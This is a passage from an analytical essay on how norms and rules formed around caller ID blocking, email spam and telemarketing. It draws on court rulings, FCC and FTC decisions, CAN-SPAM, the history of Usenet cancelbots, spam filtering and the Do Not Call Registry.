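South Carolina's courts considered a service with the same limited blocking and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Southern Bell v. Hamm*, a trial court in 1990 and the state's Supreme Court in 1991 found that caller ID violated neither the wiretap law nor any constitutional right. The state Supreme Court relied on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the US Supreme Court held that callers cannot expect the numbers they dial to stay private, because they know the telephone company records them.

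That reasoning works poorly for a new technology. If the law protects only the privacy that people already expect, judges need to know what people expect of a service that most have never used. A ruling either way would also help create the expectation that the judges claimed to find. Lee's dissertation criticises the legal tests as circular.

Other states also disagreed. Indiana's commission rejected a proposal because its blocking options were too inflexible, while the legislature passed a law forbidding the commission to require blocking. Texas regulators decided that caller ID broke the state's wiretap law, and the legislature then legalised it provided that companies offered blocking. Maryland's commission added free per-call blocking about a year after the service began. Many telephone companies opposed a federal rule, and some argued that the states should serve as "laboratory experiments"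 first. By 1993 almost forty states had caller ID or had approved it.

### The fight over people who chose nothing

As more states required blocking, the argument turned to the default for customers who expressed no preference. California had the longest dispute. Its legislature was the first to require free per-call blocking. An administrative law judge still recommended banning caller ID, even if every form of blocking were available. The California Public Utilities Commission instead allowed it on strict conditions in *Decision 92-06-065* (1992).

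The commission wanted a number to appear only with the caller's informed consent. It required the companies to offer all three kinds of blocking free and to teach customers about them before selling the service. Customers who chose nothing would get per-call blocking, except those with unlisted numbers and emergency organisations such as shelters, who would get per-line blocking with per-call enabling. The commission reasoned that people who paid for an unlisted number had already shown that they wanted privacy. It also recognised that some people would not choose because they never received the notice, did not understand it or read another language.

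The companies objected that caller ID loses value whenever callers hide their numbers. The commission answered that it should not create that value by making privacy inconvenient. It added that Centel, a phone company in Nevada, had offered customers either kind of blocking and still sold caller ID to 5.1 per cent of them within months, about the rate the Californian companies expected. Pacific Bell and GTE, the state's main local phone companies, withheld the service and asked the commission to change the default.

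The FCC then issued its first national rule, *Calling Number Identification* (1994), which required companies using the new signalling network to pass on the caller's number and to hide it, free of charge, whenever the caller dialled \*67. Companies also had to tell their customers about the code. At first the FCC refused to allow per-line blocking on interstate calls, which it considered an undue burden on recipients. On reconsideration, the FCC (1995) let customers choose per-line blocking where their state allowed it, but overrode California's policy of making it the default for people with unlisted numbers.

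California and several consumer groups challenged the FCC in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit and lost, in *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). California argued that once the FCC had let states offer per-line blocking, it had no legitimate interest in setting the default for customers who had not chosen a type of blocking. The FCC replied that California had no evidence that people with unlisted numbers wanted per-line blocking, that no other state presumed they did, and that widespread per-line blocking reduced sales of caller ID. It thought recipients should see the number unless the caller had chosen to hide it. The same equipment handled calls within and between states, so a Californian default would affect both.

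The judges asked only whether the FCC's reasoning was rational, and held that it was. They also found no federal constitutional right to keep a telephone number private. They therefore decided who could set the default, but not which default was better for customers.

California's education campaign provided some evidence on that question. From March 1996, radio, television and newspaper advertisements and material in 21 languages explained the options. Givens's *Caller ID* (1996), written for the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation, reported a survey in which 74 per cent of Californians had heard of the service and 67 per cent knew that they could hide their numbers. Pacific Bell had to postpone the launch because it could not keep up with the response. The Los Angeles Times' *State's Launch of Caller ID Is Expected to Be Delayed Again* reported that 6 million customers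 had replied by May, and that consumer activists and company executives estimated that at least 3 million of the company's 10 million customers wanted their numbers hidden.

These were estimates, since Pacific Bell would not publish the count, but a later report in the same newspaper put the share hiding their numbers at nearly half. So the FCC had been wrong to doubt that many Californians with unlisted numbers wanted per-line blocking. The default still mattered, because some 4 million customers had not replied by May. If two-fifths of them had unlisted numbers, as Californians in general did, the FCC's rule would expose about 1.6 million lines that California would have hidden. The true number was probably smaller, because people who had paid for privacy were more likely to reply.

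The campaign also exposed an older system that disclosed callers' numbers to the toll-free 800 lines they dialed, even if they used blocking. Givens writes that many callers were outraged to learn of it. Most had been giving out their numbers this way for years without knowing it.

### How a hidden number became suspect

Senator Herbert Kohl, who sponsored an unsuccessful bill to require free Caller ID blocking nationwide, predicted that callers would not hide their numbers from friends and colleagues. He compared a recipient who ignored a call from a hidden number to a homeowner who refuses to open the door when a visitor covers the peephole.

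The comparison works only if covering the peephole is unusual. Let *w* be the share of calls that are unwanted, *u* the share of unwanted callers who hide their numbers, and *h* the share of other callers who do. The chance that a hidden call is unwanted is then

*wu* / (*wu* + (1 − *w*)*h*).

Suppose one call in ten is unwanted and four-fifths of unwanted callers hide their numbers. These figures are only illustrative.

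| Other callers who hide their numbers | Chance that a hidden call is unwanted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 15% |

Ignoring hidden calls is sensible in the first case, but in the second it would mean missing many welcome ones. The default influences *h*, and so what recipients can reasonably infer from a hidden number. Ordinary callers who want people to answer then have a reason to stop hiding their numbers, which makes the remaining hidden calls look worse.

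Pacific Bell tried to start this process in California. The service began there in July 1996, and by November the company was advertising that callers who hid their numbers might go unanswered. The advertisements read, "Even your mother won't know it's you," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Call Your Mother* (1996). One subscriber in Hollywood was already rejecting all hidden calls. This confused friends who had not realised that blocking could have this effect, and who were learning what he expected of callers when they failed to reach him.

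In 1998 Pacific Bell began offering anonymous call rejection, which automatically turned away calls from hidden numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *PacBell's Controversial Blocking Service to Begin* quotes the recording telling callers to redial with \*82 and reveal their number, use a pay phone, or pay for an operator. The Pennsylvania judges had found much the same alternatives absurd eight years earlier. A consumer group objected that businesses could use the feature to make customers hand over their numbers for marketing.

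California's regulators allowed it. In its *Final Opinion on Pacific Bell's Marketing Practices and Strategies* (2001), the California Public Utilities Commission held that recipients had every right not to answer, and that callers had no absolute right to reach them anonymously. The commission was more critical of Pacific Bell's sales methods. The company had told staff to give customers "a bias towards Selective Blocking", its name for per-call blocking. Under one script, staff warned customers with hidden numbers that their calls might go unanswered, but did not mention that dialing \*82 would solve the problem.

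A contractor went further and told customers the change was a free "upgrade", although it had described the same change to Pacific Bell as a "downgrade". It phoned 278,010 customers and switched about 107,000 before complaints led the company to stop the campaign and check each customer's choice. The commission fined Pacific Bell $25.55 million for its scripts and other misleading sales practices. The fine was the largest the commission had ever imposed, but little more than a day's profit for the parent company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Bell Fined for Its Sales Tactics*.

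### Screening becomes ordinary

The Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) describes a July 2020 survey in which eight in ten US adults said they did not generally answer mobile calls from unknown numbers. Of all adults, 67 per cent said they let the call ring but checked any voicemail, and 14 per cent said they usually ignored the voicemail too.

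Customs differ between countries. An international YouGov survey found that 13 per cent of Americans often answered calls from numbers they did not recognise, compared with 32 per cent of people in India. Across all the countries, 34 per cent of people aged 55 and over never answered such calls, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The older group had spent much of their lives answering without knowing who was calling, so upbringing alone does not explain the change.

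Recent surveys suggest that people who screen their calls miss important ones. In April 2026, ConsumerAffairs' *Why Americans are letting calls go to voicemail* reported that 82 per cent of Americans ignored even important calls for fear of scams. In July, ConsumerAffairs reported a survey by the privacy company Cloaked, in which 66 per cent had missed an important call while screening. Cloaked has a commercial interest in such findings, and neither figure shows how often this happens. Both are consistent with the result from Pew, a research organisation with nothing to sell.

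### Whether the norm formed by itself

Screening alone is a habit rather than a norm. The related norm is that callers should let recipients see who is calling, and that those who hide their numbers cannot complain if nobody answers. Recipients punish a breach by ignoring the call. They lose almost nothing by doing so, and no law requires it. But the surveys measure what people do, not what they think callers should do, so they are only indirect evidence of a shared expectation. People now also ignore visible numbers they don't recognize, partly because of automated sales calls and falsified numbers.

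The practice arose without anyone ordering it, because recipients found the display useful and lost little by ignoring a call. But it depended on decisions by telephone companies and regulators. The companies first designed the service to show every number. Regulators then made blocking free and required companies to honour it, so hiding a number became a choice from which recipients could draw conclusions. The FCC kept display as the general default, and Pacific Bell spent heavily to get Californians to adopt it.

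The best test would be a place with the opposite default, but the nearest example, the Canadian province of New Brunswick, is a poor one because no more than 4 per cent of telephone customers there had unlisted numbers. Clark noted in 1996 that the province's telephone company had hidden all unlisted numbers since it introduced caller ID in 1991, and that 25 per cent of its residential customers still bought the service. In California, nearly half of customers hid their numbers, but fewer than 3,000 had asked for anonymous call rejection just before it launched, even though it was free and Pacific Bell had more than a million caller ID subscribers. This is weak evidence because the feature was new, but it fits the idea that recipients turn against hidden numbers more slowly when many ordinary callers hide theirs.

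Early agreement about Caller ID was also narrower than people's later habits suggest. Most people could accept losing some anonymity in return for fewer interruptions, but someone calling from a shelter did not get the same trade. Blocking could hide the number, but if the other person rejected hidden calls, the caller had to reveal it, find another telephone or give up.

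## Email spam: a shared norm without an enforceable penalty

Anyone who disliked calls from hidden numbers could punish the caller by not answering. E-mail users agreed far more widely in disliking spam, or unsolicited bulk messages, but they had no equally good way to punish the senders. Spam grew from 7 per cent of e-mail in 2001 to over half by late 2003, according to the legal website FindLaw. Until then the US Congress had left the problem to users, internet providers, marketers and the states.

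### A rule that users wrote down

The first known mass e-mail advertisement went out on 3 May 1978. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, invited several hundred users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to a presentation of new machines. Almost everyone who reacted objected, and for a long time nobody tried it again. Digital hoped to sell computers to these people, so it had reason to care what they thought.

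In 1995 Sally Hambridge of Intel set down much of netiquette in RFC 1855, one of the numbered documents in which the internet's engineers publish standards and advice. She told users not to send people large amounts of unsolicited information. Four years later, *DON'T SPEW* (RFC 2635; Hambridge and Lunde, 1999) dealt with spam alone. Both documents gave advice that nobody was required to follow.

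Hambridge and Lunde objected mainly that spam made other people pay for the sender's advertising. A paper advertisement cost the sender about $1 per address in the United States, while bulk e-mail cost about a hundredth of a cent. Recipients and their providers bore most of the rest, in connection charges, disk space and new equipment. Some mail service broke down under the load every day. They wrote that responsible users had come to see spam as "theft of service". They also thought it rude, and compared the spammer to a gatecrasher who shouts through a megaphone at a party and then complains of discrimination when the guests object.

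Whether this was a norm in the full sense depends on the senders. In 1978 the people who could send bulk mail and the people who would receive it belonged to one small community. By 1999, Hambridge and Lunde complained, many businesses had come online without learning that community's culture. Some marketers also wanted a narrower rule. *Spam Legislation in the United States* (Sorkin 2003) cites the president of the Direct Marketing Association as one of those who would apply the word "spam" only to fraudulent mail. Users and network operators therefore shared a norm against all unsolicited bulk mail, while marketers accepted only part of it. Most spammers must have known about the broader norm, because people told them about it at length.

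### Canter and Siegel

The most famous breach took place on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two Arizona lawyers, advertised their help with the "green card lottery", a draw for US residence permits. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, they hired a programmer to write a script that posted the advertisement in 5,500 newsgroups. The script posted a separate copy in each group, so people who followed several groups saw it repeatedly. Most reading software would have shown each user a single message addressed to many groups only once. Immigration lawyers were angry too, because entering the lottery took only a postcard.

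Users began responding within minutes and sent the couple thousands of abusive messages. One Australian sent 1,000 bogus requests for information a day, and a 16-year-old threatened to burn down their office. The computer that delivered their mail crashed repeatedly, and after three days their provider, Internet Direct, closed the account. Another provider, Netcom, had cautioned Canter before, and it cancelled his service when he announced that he would keep advertising this way.

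The couple claimed to have made over $100,000, founded a company called Cybersell to advertise for others, and signed a contract for a book on making a fortune online. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that they argued in the book that the community's codes of behaviour had no legal standing and that they didn't have to respect them.

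This case is useful because an adequate penalty was almost the only thing missing. Users agreed on the norm, knew exactly who had broken it, and reacted at once. The restraint condition weighs the gain from a breach against the likely loss. Here the chance of being identified was close to 100 per cent, but the loss was too small. The $100,000 is the couple's own figure, and they had reason to exaggerate because they were selling advice on how to repeat their success. But even a tenth of it would have paid for many replacement accounts.

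Canter later received a more serious penalty when Tennessee disbarred him in 1997 over his internet advertising, but it came from the legal profession's official disciplinary system, and he had already stopped practising law.

### Deleting other people's messages

Usenet, unlike e-mail, let an author withdraw a message by sending a "cancel", an instruction to every server to delete its copy. Servers did not check who had sent the cancel, so anyone could forge one in the author's name. Soon after the green card advertisement, the programmer Arnt Gulbrandsen wrote software that cancelled this kind of mass posting, and others followed. In December 1994 the writer Michael Wolff advertised his book *Net Chat* in 150 newsgroups. A few days later, according to Goldman's *War of the Cancelbots*, someone known only as CancelMoose deleted every copy.

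The volunteers who ran these cancelbots tried to judge messages by quantity and ignore their content. They usually used the Breidbart Index, which takes the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy of a message reaches and adds up the results. One message addressed to nine groups scores 3, while nine separate copies, each posted to one group, score 9. The volunteers treated a score of 20 within 45 days as grounds for deletion, and Canter and Siegel's advertisement would have scored about 5,500. Chris Lewis, the best-known canceller, said that "spam is spam" and applied the rule even to mass postings by a seriously ill campaigner for voluntary euthanasia with whom he sympathised.

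Such rules made the deletions easier to defend, but anyone could use the technique. In September 1996 someone used a cancelbot to attack newsgroups on Jewish and Asian topics, and Lewis had to restore more than 25,000 posts.

Since spammers had little to lose, the volunteers who cancelled spam also put pressure on the spammers' providers. Their strongest threat was the "Usenet Death Penalty", which Skirvin (1999) describes in *Cancel Messages*, a guide for Usenet users. If a provider tolerated abuse for weeks, the volunteers warned it and then held a public discussion. If the discussion ended in agreement, the provider had a week to act. Otherwise, the volunteers cancelled everything its customers posted until the abuse stopped. Skirvin thought the threat alone was enough to make most providers clean up.

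Netcom was one of them. Its marketing chief said the company had taken the threat very seriously because many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet, according to Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998). Ordinary complaints had worked much less well on another large provider, UUNet. A British administrator told Reuters (1997) that he had sent it about fifty in a week and received only form letters. A provider would lose customers if its users could no longer post, so the threat could hurt a provider even though it could not hurt the spammer. It would also hurt the innocent customers Lemley worried about.

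By 1998 Lewis estimated that spam and the cancel messages sent to remove it made up 80 per cent of Usenet traffic. More and more sites were refusing to process cancels while relying on the volunteers to remove spam before it reached them. On 3 April about forty volunteers stopped cancelling spam. Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* quotes a statement by Lewis that too many providers were "sluggish and rely on us to clean up their messes". The group wanted providers to install filters and stop their own customers from spamming.

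The predicted collapse happened only on a small scale. Some servers and small providers without filters crashed, and the volunteers went back to work after two weeks. Lewis said the strike had drawn attention to the problem and pushed smaller providers into filtering. The strike showed less about how much spam the volunteers had been holding back, because one of the most active cancellers, a program called Cosmo Roadkill, never stopped. Skirvin, whose guide covers the following months, says this program cancelled most of Usenet's spam by itself. If its operator had joined the strike, the damage might have been far worse.

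Cosmo Roadkill also made mistakes, and its operator never answered complaints. Users had come to depend on an enforcer as unaccountable as the advertisers they objected to. Hambridge and Lunde wrote that by 1999 the cancels were generating as much traffic as the spam, and administrators were turning to filters instead.

### Why complaints did not work on e-mail

Nobody could cancel an e-mail, because each copy went straight to the recipient's own provider. Recipients could only delete the message or complain, and complaining could make things worse. Spammers often forged the sender's address, so angry replies went to an innocent person or to nobody. When spam reached a mailing list, dozens or hundreds of subscribers would reply asking to be removed, and everyone else on the list received those replies.

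A reply that reached the spammer confirmed that somebody read mail at that address, which made the address more valuable. Hambridge and Lunde report tests in which people sent removal requests from new accounts used for nothing else. In over 80 per cent of cases, a flood of spam followed, mostly from senders other than the one contacted. Hambridge and Lunde therefore advised against replying at all. Calling the business on a toll-free number had been somewhat effective, probably because the business paid for the call.

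The rest of the explanation is arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost of sending one message, *v* the profit on one sale, and *r* the share of recipients who buy. Sending pays whenever

*r* × *v* > *c*,

so the break-even response rate is *c* / *v*. The table takes its costs from Hambridge and Lunde and assumes a profit of $20 per sale.

| Medium | Cost of a million messages | Sales needed to break even | Break-even response rate |
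|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mail | $1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Bulk e-mail, 1999 | $100 | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |

A direct-mail advertiser has to find people who might want the product, so it pays for good lists and removes dead addresses. A spammer can ignore everyone's preferences, because a message can be profitable even if 999,995 of every million recipients resent it.

The 2008 study *Spamalytics* measured how often spam led to a purchase. Computer scientists from the University of California took control of part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed its messages to link to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy. Almost 350 million messages over 26 days produced 28 attempted purchases, averaging nearly $100 each. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million messages, which would have brought in about $8 per million messages.

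At the 1999 cost of $100 per million, such a campaign would have lost more than $90 on every million messages. Spam could be profitable at that response rate only if sending cost almost nothing, as it does for someone who controls other people's computers. Volunteers and providers had helped to drive spammers towards this method by closing their accounts. Metchis (2010), in *Spam That Ill O' The ISP*, found that providers had largely forced spammers off legitimate services and onto foreign relays and hijacked systems. Spammers who moved became harder to trace and no longer had accounts that providers could close.

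By the same figures, a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have been enough to stop them, since it comes to $10 per million messages, more than the campaign took in per million. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, proposed a form of e-mail postage in 2004, but according to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the idea that e-mail should be free had already prevailed.

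### Self-regulation and the case against a law

Congress considered a ban on unsolicited commercial e-mail in 1997 but did not pass it. Salon (1998) reported that Congress had again passed no spam law that year, in the hope that some form of self-regulation would work. Meanwhile, internet providers used existing law against spammers. EarthLink won a $2 million consent judgment against Cyber Promotions and its founder, the notorious spammer Sanford Wallace (Internet News, *EarthLink Wins $2 Million Judgment Against Cyber Promotions*, 1998). The judgment also barred Wallace from many kinds of spamming.

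Sorkin (2001), in *Technical & Legal Approaches to Unsolicited Electronic Mail*, judged social pressure and industry self-regulation "almost entirely ineffectual" against spam. He thought filters had done better than persuasion but often blocked legitimate mail. He also thought lawsuits had helped somewhat in the most extreme cases, but that laws in general had done no better than technology.

Sorkin preferred to combine technical and legal measures. Engineers could design their defences so that a spammer would have to break the law to get around them, and providers could block anyone who evaded the law. In the same passage, reprinted in Word to the Wise's *Want some history?* (2018), he called such coordination unlikely because people did not agree on what spam was, and he expected an arms race in which innocent people would get hurt.

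The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued against legislation. It thought the worst spammers would simply move abroad, leaving the law to burden legitimate firms, which were already turning to opt-in lists. It expected lawmakers to struggle to define "unsolicited" and "commercial", for instance when a newsletter carried advertisements or a political mailing linked to a business. It also warned that letting people sue for money would set off "spam hunts", and that a ban on false return addresses would threaten anonymous speech. Cato recommended filters, which could let each user decide whether to receive mail from strangers, and thought some form of postage might become feasible.

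In another article, the Cato Institute accepted that spam was a huge problem and that the solution was to shift costs back to the sender, so it disagreed with the anti-spam campaigners partly about method. But Cato also held that businesses selling legitimate products had as much right as anyone to use e-mail, which many users rejected.

The early state laws support Cato's prediction about the worst spammers. Thirty-six states passed spam laws between 1997 and 2003, and Sorkin concluded that most spammers seemed to ignore them entirely. At least twenty-four states required a label, usually "ADV:" at the start of the subject line, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that very few spammers used it. Delaware made unsolicited bulk commercial e-mail a crime in 1999 but had not tried to enforce the law by 2003.

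Laws that were stronger on paper do not seem to have made much difference either. The European Union's opt-in consent requirement had limited effect, perhaps because about 90 per cent of e-mail sent to Europeans came from elsewhere. An opt-in law would also have required little change from mainstream companies that already asked for consent.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act requires

In December 2003 Congress passed the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, known as CAN-SPAM. The act applies to commercial e-mail, except for messages about an existing transaction or relationship, such as receipts. Under certain conditions, it lets a business e-mail strangers without first asking their permission.

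- The message must not falsify its sender or the route it took.
- The subject line must not mislead.
- The message must make clear that it is an advertisement, although it needs no label in the subject line unless it is sexually explicit.
- It must include the sender's postal address.
- It must offer a working way to opt out, and the sender must stop within ten business days of a request.

Falsifying routing information can be a crime. A business that knowingly lets others promote it through unlawful messages may also be liable. The FTC is mainly responsible for enforcing the act. State officials and internet providers can also sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce it, according to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

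CAN-SPAM also overrode state laws that regulated commercial e-mail, except for their rules against deception. The overridden laws included an opt-in law that California had just passed and that had not yet taken effect. Supporters of a single federal rule argued that a sender usually cannot tell which state an e-mail address is in. That is a fair objection to fifty different rules, but a national opt-in rule would have met it equally well. Congress instead chose an opt-out rule, which suited marketers.

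The act allowed for a national "Do Not E-Mail" registry on the model of the Do Not Call Registry for telephone sales. In 2004 the FTC advised against creating one, partly because spammers could use it as a list of working addresses. The tests with removal requests had already shown that spammers might misuse such a list.

### Two measurements of compliance

In 2005 the FTC reported that 89 per cent of large online retailers honoured opt-out requests, but research on spam itself seemed to show the opposite. A university researcher sampled 1,133 of about 4,800 messages that arrived in five e-mail accounts in June 2004, and another 801 of about 1,900 in autumn 2006. The researcher checked each message against three basic requirements and tested the opt-out links.

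| Requirement | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line shows what the message is selling | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| Postal address | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| Working opt-out | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| All three | 14.3% | 5.7% |

The test of subject lines was stricter than the law, which forbids misleading subject lines but does not require informative ones. One pharmacy advertisement's subject line, "It's not a dream", is vague but might be lawful. The 2006 sample also came from only two of the five accounts, which may explain part of the fall in compliance. But the address and opt-out results leave little room for interpretation, and the researcher had excluded obvious frauds such as fake bank messages, whose inclusion would have made compliance look worse. Online pharmacies sent the most messages in 2004, and only one of their 179 messages met all three requirements.

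Both findings can be true because the FTC counted firms and the researcher counted messages. Suppose 900 firms honour opt-outs and each sends 10,000 messages a month, while 100 spammers ignore them and each sends 10 million. The firms that comply are then 90 per cent of senders but send less than 1 per cent of the messages.

A fine or a bad reputation would hurt retailers, which had names, premises and customers they wanted to keep, but an anonymous pharmacy selling through hijacked computers had little to fear from either. Retailers also gained little by emailing people who had asked them to stop. Even so, 11 per cent of them did not honour the requests.

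The comparison also shows that CAN-SPAM could do little for a norm like Usenet's. It gave a firm rule to businesses that were mostly willing to follow one, but the rule was weaker than users wanted because it let each new sender email them at least once. Sorkin suspected that the earlier state laws, by focusing on fraud, had encouraged legitimate marketers to start emailing strangers.

### Filters that judge the message

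Since neither disapproval nor the law could stop the worst spammers, engineers focused on the messages instead. Brunton's history *Spam* describes this as a shift from dealing with spammers to dealing with spam itself.

The programmer Paul Graham popularised one of the most influential methods, the Bayesian filter, in 2002. The filter starts with a user's past mail, already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. For each word, it calculates how likely a message containing that word is to be spam. It then combines these probabilities for the words in a new message. For three words with probabilities *a*, *b* and *d*, the result is

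*abd* / (*abd* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)).

This calculation treats the words as independent and assumes equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. Suppose a linguist receives a message containing "free", which alone gives a 90 per cent chance of spam, and "offer", which gives 80 per cent. Together they give a 97 per cent chance. If the message also contains "syntax", which has appeared almost only in her legitimate mail (2 per cent), the chance falls to 42 per cent and the message gets through. For a plumber, "syntax" might make no difference. Metchis considered such filters the best remedy for individual users because they adapt to each person's mail.

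But an email's words do not show whether the sender and recipient know each other. Brunton describes how the researchers Cormack and Lynam tried to build a standard test collection from the emails of the energy company Enron, which regulators had made public after the company collapsed. They found it hard to say whether many stock tips, betting pools and religious messages were spam, because a stock tip from a stranger is spam but the same tip from a colleague is office talk. They settled on a definition that required the sender to have no current relationship with the recipient. The norm against spam had been about strangers from the beginning, so a filter that reads only the text can enforce it only approximately.

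Spammers also adapted to the filters. According to Word to the Wise, a consultancy on e-mail delivery, one profitable San Francisco company had staff write test messages by hand until one got through. It sent that text in bulk until the filters began blocking it, then started again. The FTC fined the company almost a million dollars in 2006, and it went bankrupt soon afterwards. The consultancy credits a multi-billion-dollar filtering industry, more than the law, with keeping inboxes usable. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, an estimated 160 billion spam messages are still sent each day, nearly half of all e-mail.

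### Authentication and the rules of the mail providers

Hambridge and Lunde had noted that the internet's designers built no strong authentication into its mail system. Senders could therefore easily falsify the identity that a message displays, a practice called spoofing. Engineers later added three checks. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain, such as a shop's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. The third, DMARC, links the other two to the address that the recipient sees and lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails.

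These checks establish which domain sent a message, but a spammer can still register a new domain and pass all three. Knowing the domain lets a provider track its reputation. The provider can then treat a domain's new mail according to the mail it sent before, and can be wary of domains with no history.

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail services in May 2025, and later that year Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules. Google's requirements go further than CAN-SPAM in several ways.

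| | CAN-SPAM | Google's bulk-sender rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone sending commercial e-mail | Anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts |
| Proof of identity | True routing information and a postal address | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Opting out | A working method, honoured within ten business days | One click for marketing mail, honoured within two days |
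| Complaints | No limit | Fewer than 3 per 1,000 messages |
| Penalty | Lawsuits, fines and, for some frauds, prison | The spam folder or rejection |

Gmail's limit on complaints gives each recipient's disapproval more effect. In 1999, a recipient who wanted to object had to work out who had sent the message, and replying risked attracting more spam. A Gmail user can click a button, and Google adds that complaint to everyone else's. For a sender of 5,000 messages, 15 complaints are enough to reach the limit. The penalty also matters to an honest business, which can lose access to a large share of its customers at once.

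This comes closer to enforcing the original norm than anything before it, because recipients can complain even about messages that fully comply with CAN-SPAM. But a few gatekeepers write and enforce the rules, and a sender they block by mistake has little recourse, much like the Usenet users whose posts Cosmo Roadkill deleted.

Some companies avoid the penalty by having others send the mail. Word to the Wise describes retailers that hire affiliates to send unsolicited mail because they know that sending it themselves would damage their standing with the providers. Any complaints then count against the affiliate's domain. Filters can't penalize the retailer, but a court can if the FTC shows that the retailer knew what the affiliate was doing.

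## Telemarketing and robocalls: from an industry opt-out list to federal law

Telemarketing seemed better suited to self-regulation than spam. Most telemarketers were firms with names, offices and customers, and many belonged to a trade association that could write rules for them. The American industry ran its own do-not-call list for eighteen years before the federal government opened one.

### The industry's own list

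The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), a trade body for firms that sell directly to customers by post, telephone and e-mail, started its Telephone Preference Service in 1985. People who did not want sales calls registered with the association, which kept their names on file for five years. Members removed those names from their own lists of prospects (Goldberger, *A Message from the Direct Marketing Association*). As an industry code, the service did not bind firms outside the association.

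When the FTC proposed a federal list in January 2002, the DMA called it unnecessary and expensive. According to the trade publication Chief Marketer, the association said its own list covered 80 per cent of the industry, while the FTC's would cover less than half of telemarketing calls. Its chief executive, H. Robert Wientzen, said the government was punishing reliable marketers "for the sins of the fly-by-night scammers".

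The DMA had a point about coverage, because the law barred the FTC from regulating banks, insurers, airlines and telephone companies. But the DMA's list protected only the people on it, and it held 4.5 million names in 2002, after seventeen years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Telemarketing* (2004), a briefing for the US Congress. The federal list opened in 2003, and people had registered more than 50 million numbers by the end of that year. Many people evidently wanted such a list, so probably few had heard of the DMA's. The association also had little reason to advertise it, since every new name meant one fewer prospect for its members.

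The DMA also warned that the proposed federal list endangered an industry with 6 million workers and $661 billion in annual sales. But the list would protect only households, and about $385 billion of those sales were to other businesses, according to DMA figures that the Congressional Research Service reprints.

Even people who had registered could not easily tell whether the system worked. If a salesman called anyway, they had no way to know whether he worked for a firm outside the association or for a member that had ignored the list.

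### A right to refuse one company at a time

Congress had already intervened once, with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which required the FCC to balance household privacy against telemarketers' interests. Under the FCC's rules, telemarketers could call homes only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., and had to say who they were and how to reach them. The act also required consent before anyone used an automatic dialler, or a recorded or artificial voice, to call a mobile phone. Recorded sales messages to homes needed consent too, unless the company already did business with the household.

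In 1992 the FCC considered a national do-not-call list for ordinary sales calls by live staff, but rejected it because of concerns about cost, the accuracy of the list, the security of telemarketers' business data and the privacy of people with unlisted numbers. Instead, it required each company to keep its own list of people who had asked it to stop calling, and honour each request for ten years. If the company called more than once in the year after a request, the household could sue, usually in a small claims court. The FTC adopted a similar company-by-company rule in 1995.

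Under the rule, consumers had to opt out separately with each seller. In 2002 the FTC estimated that about 3,000 telemarketers would have to pay for access to a national do-not-call list. If each had called the same household once and stopped when asked, the household would have received about eight calls a day for a year without any company breaking the law.

Many companies did not obey the rule. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2003) told Congress that consumers found it extremely burdensome, companies could easily break it, and officials could hardly enforce it. Complaints to the FTC about telemarketing had risen more than eightfold between 1997 and 1999. In the FTC's account, given in Parnes's *Remarks to Direct Marketing Association* (2007), companies often ignored requests to stop. Some telemarketers hung up or did not identify themselves, so consumers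 had nobody to ask, and consumers who did ask could not check that the company had recorded their request. People instead left the telephone unanswered or bought caller ID.

Parnes told the DMA that the FTC always viewed self-regulation as "the best first approach", but that it was not working in this case. Her agency had replaced self-regulation, so she had some interest in saying this. But the complaints were made at the time, and no consumer who commented on the proposed federal list defended telemarketing. Consumers broadly agreed, but sellers did not share their view, so, as with spam, there was a common grievance but not a norm.

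This history complicates the premise that an early law does worse than waiting. The 1992 rule was an early law that did badly, mainly because it relied on the same private requests and refusals that had already failed. Most of the FCC's objections to a national list proved answerable. The FTC's version stored only telephone numbers, which addressed much of the privacy concern, and telemarketers paid fees for access. The FTC expected to need about $16 million to set up and enforce the list, a small sum compared with the $296 billion in sales that telemarketers made to consumers in 2002.

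One benefit of waiting was that the states experimented in the meantime. By January 2003, at least 27 had passed do-not-call laws. So many people tried to register that some state telephone systems crashed, which showed strong demand. A company selling nationwide had to pay an estimated $10,139 a year for the separate state lists, so a single list had advantages for telemarketers too. But households put up with unwanted calls for another decade while this evidence accumulated.

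### The National Do Not Call Registry

The FTC announced the National Do Not Call Registry in December 2002. The following June, the FCC extended the rules to industries the FTC could not regulate, which closed much of the gap the DMA had pointed to. Consumers register a number once, for free, by phone or online. Telemarketers buy access to the list and must download a fresh copy at least every 31 days. By 2009, the penalty for calling a listed number was up to $16,000 per call.

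The American Teleservices Association, which represents telemarketers, challenged the rules in court, arguing that they violated telemarketers' right to free speech and could eliminate up to 2 million jobs. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules. A district court struck down the Registry in 2003, but Congress moved within hours to authorise it.

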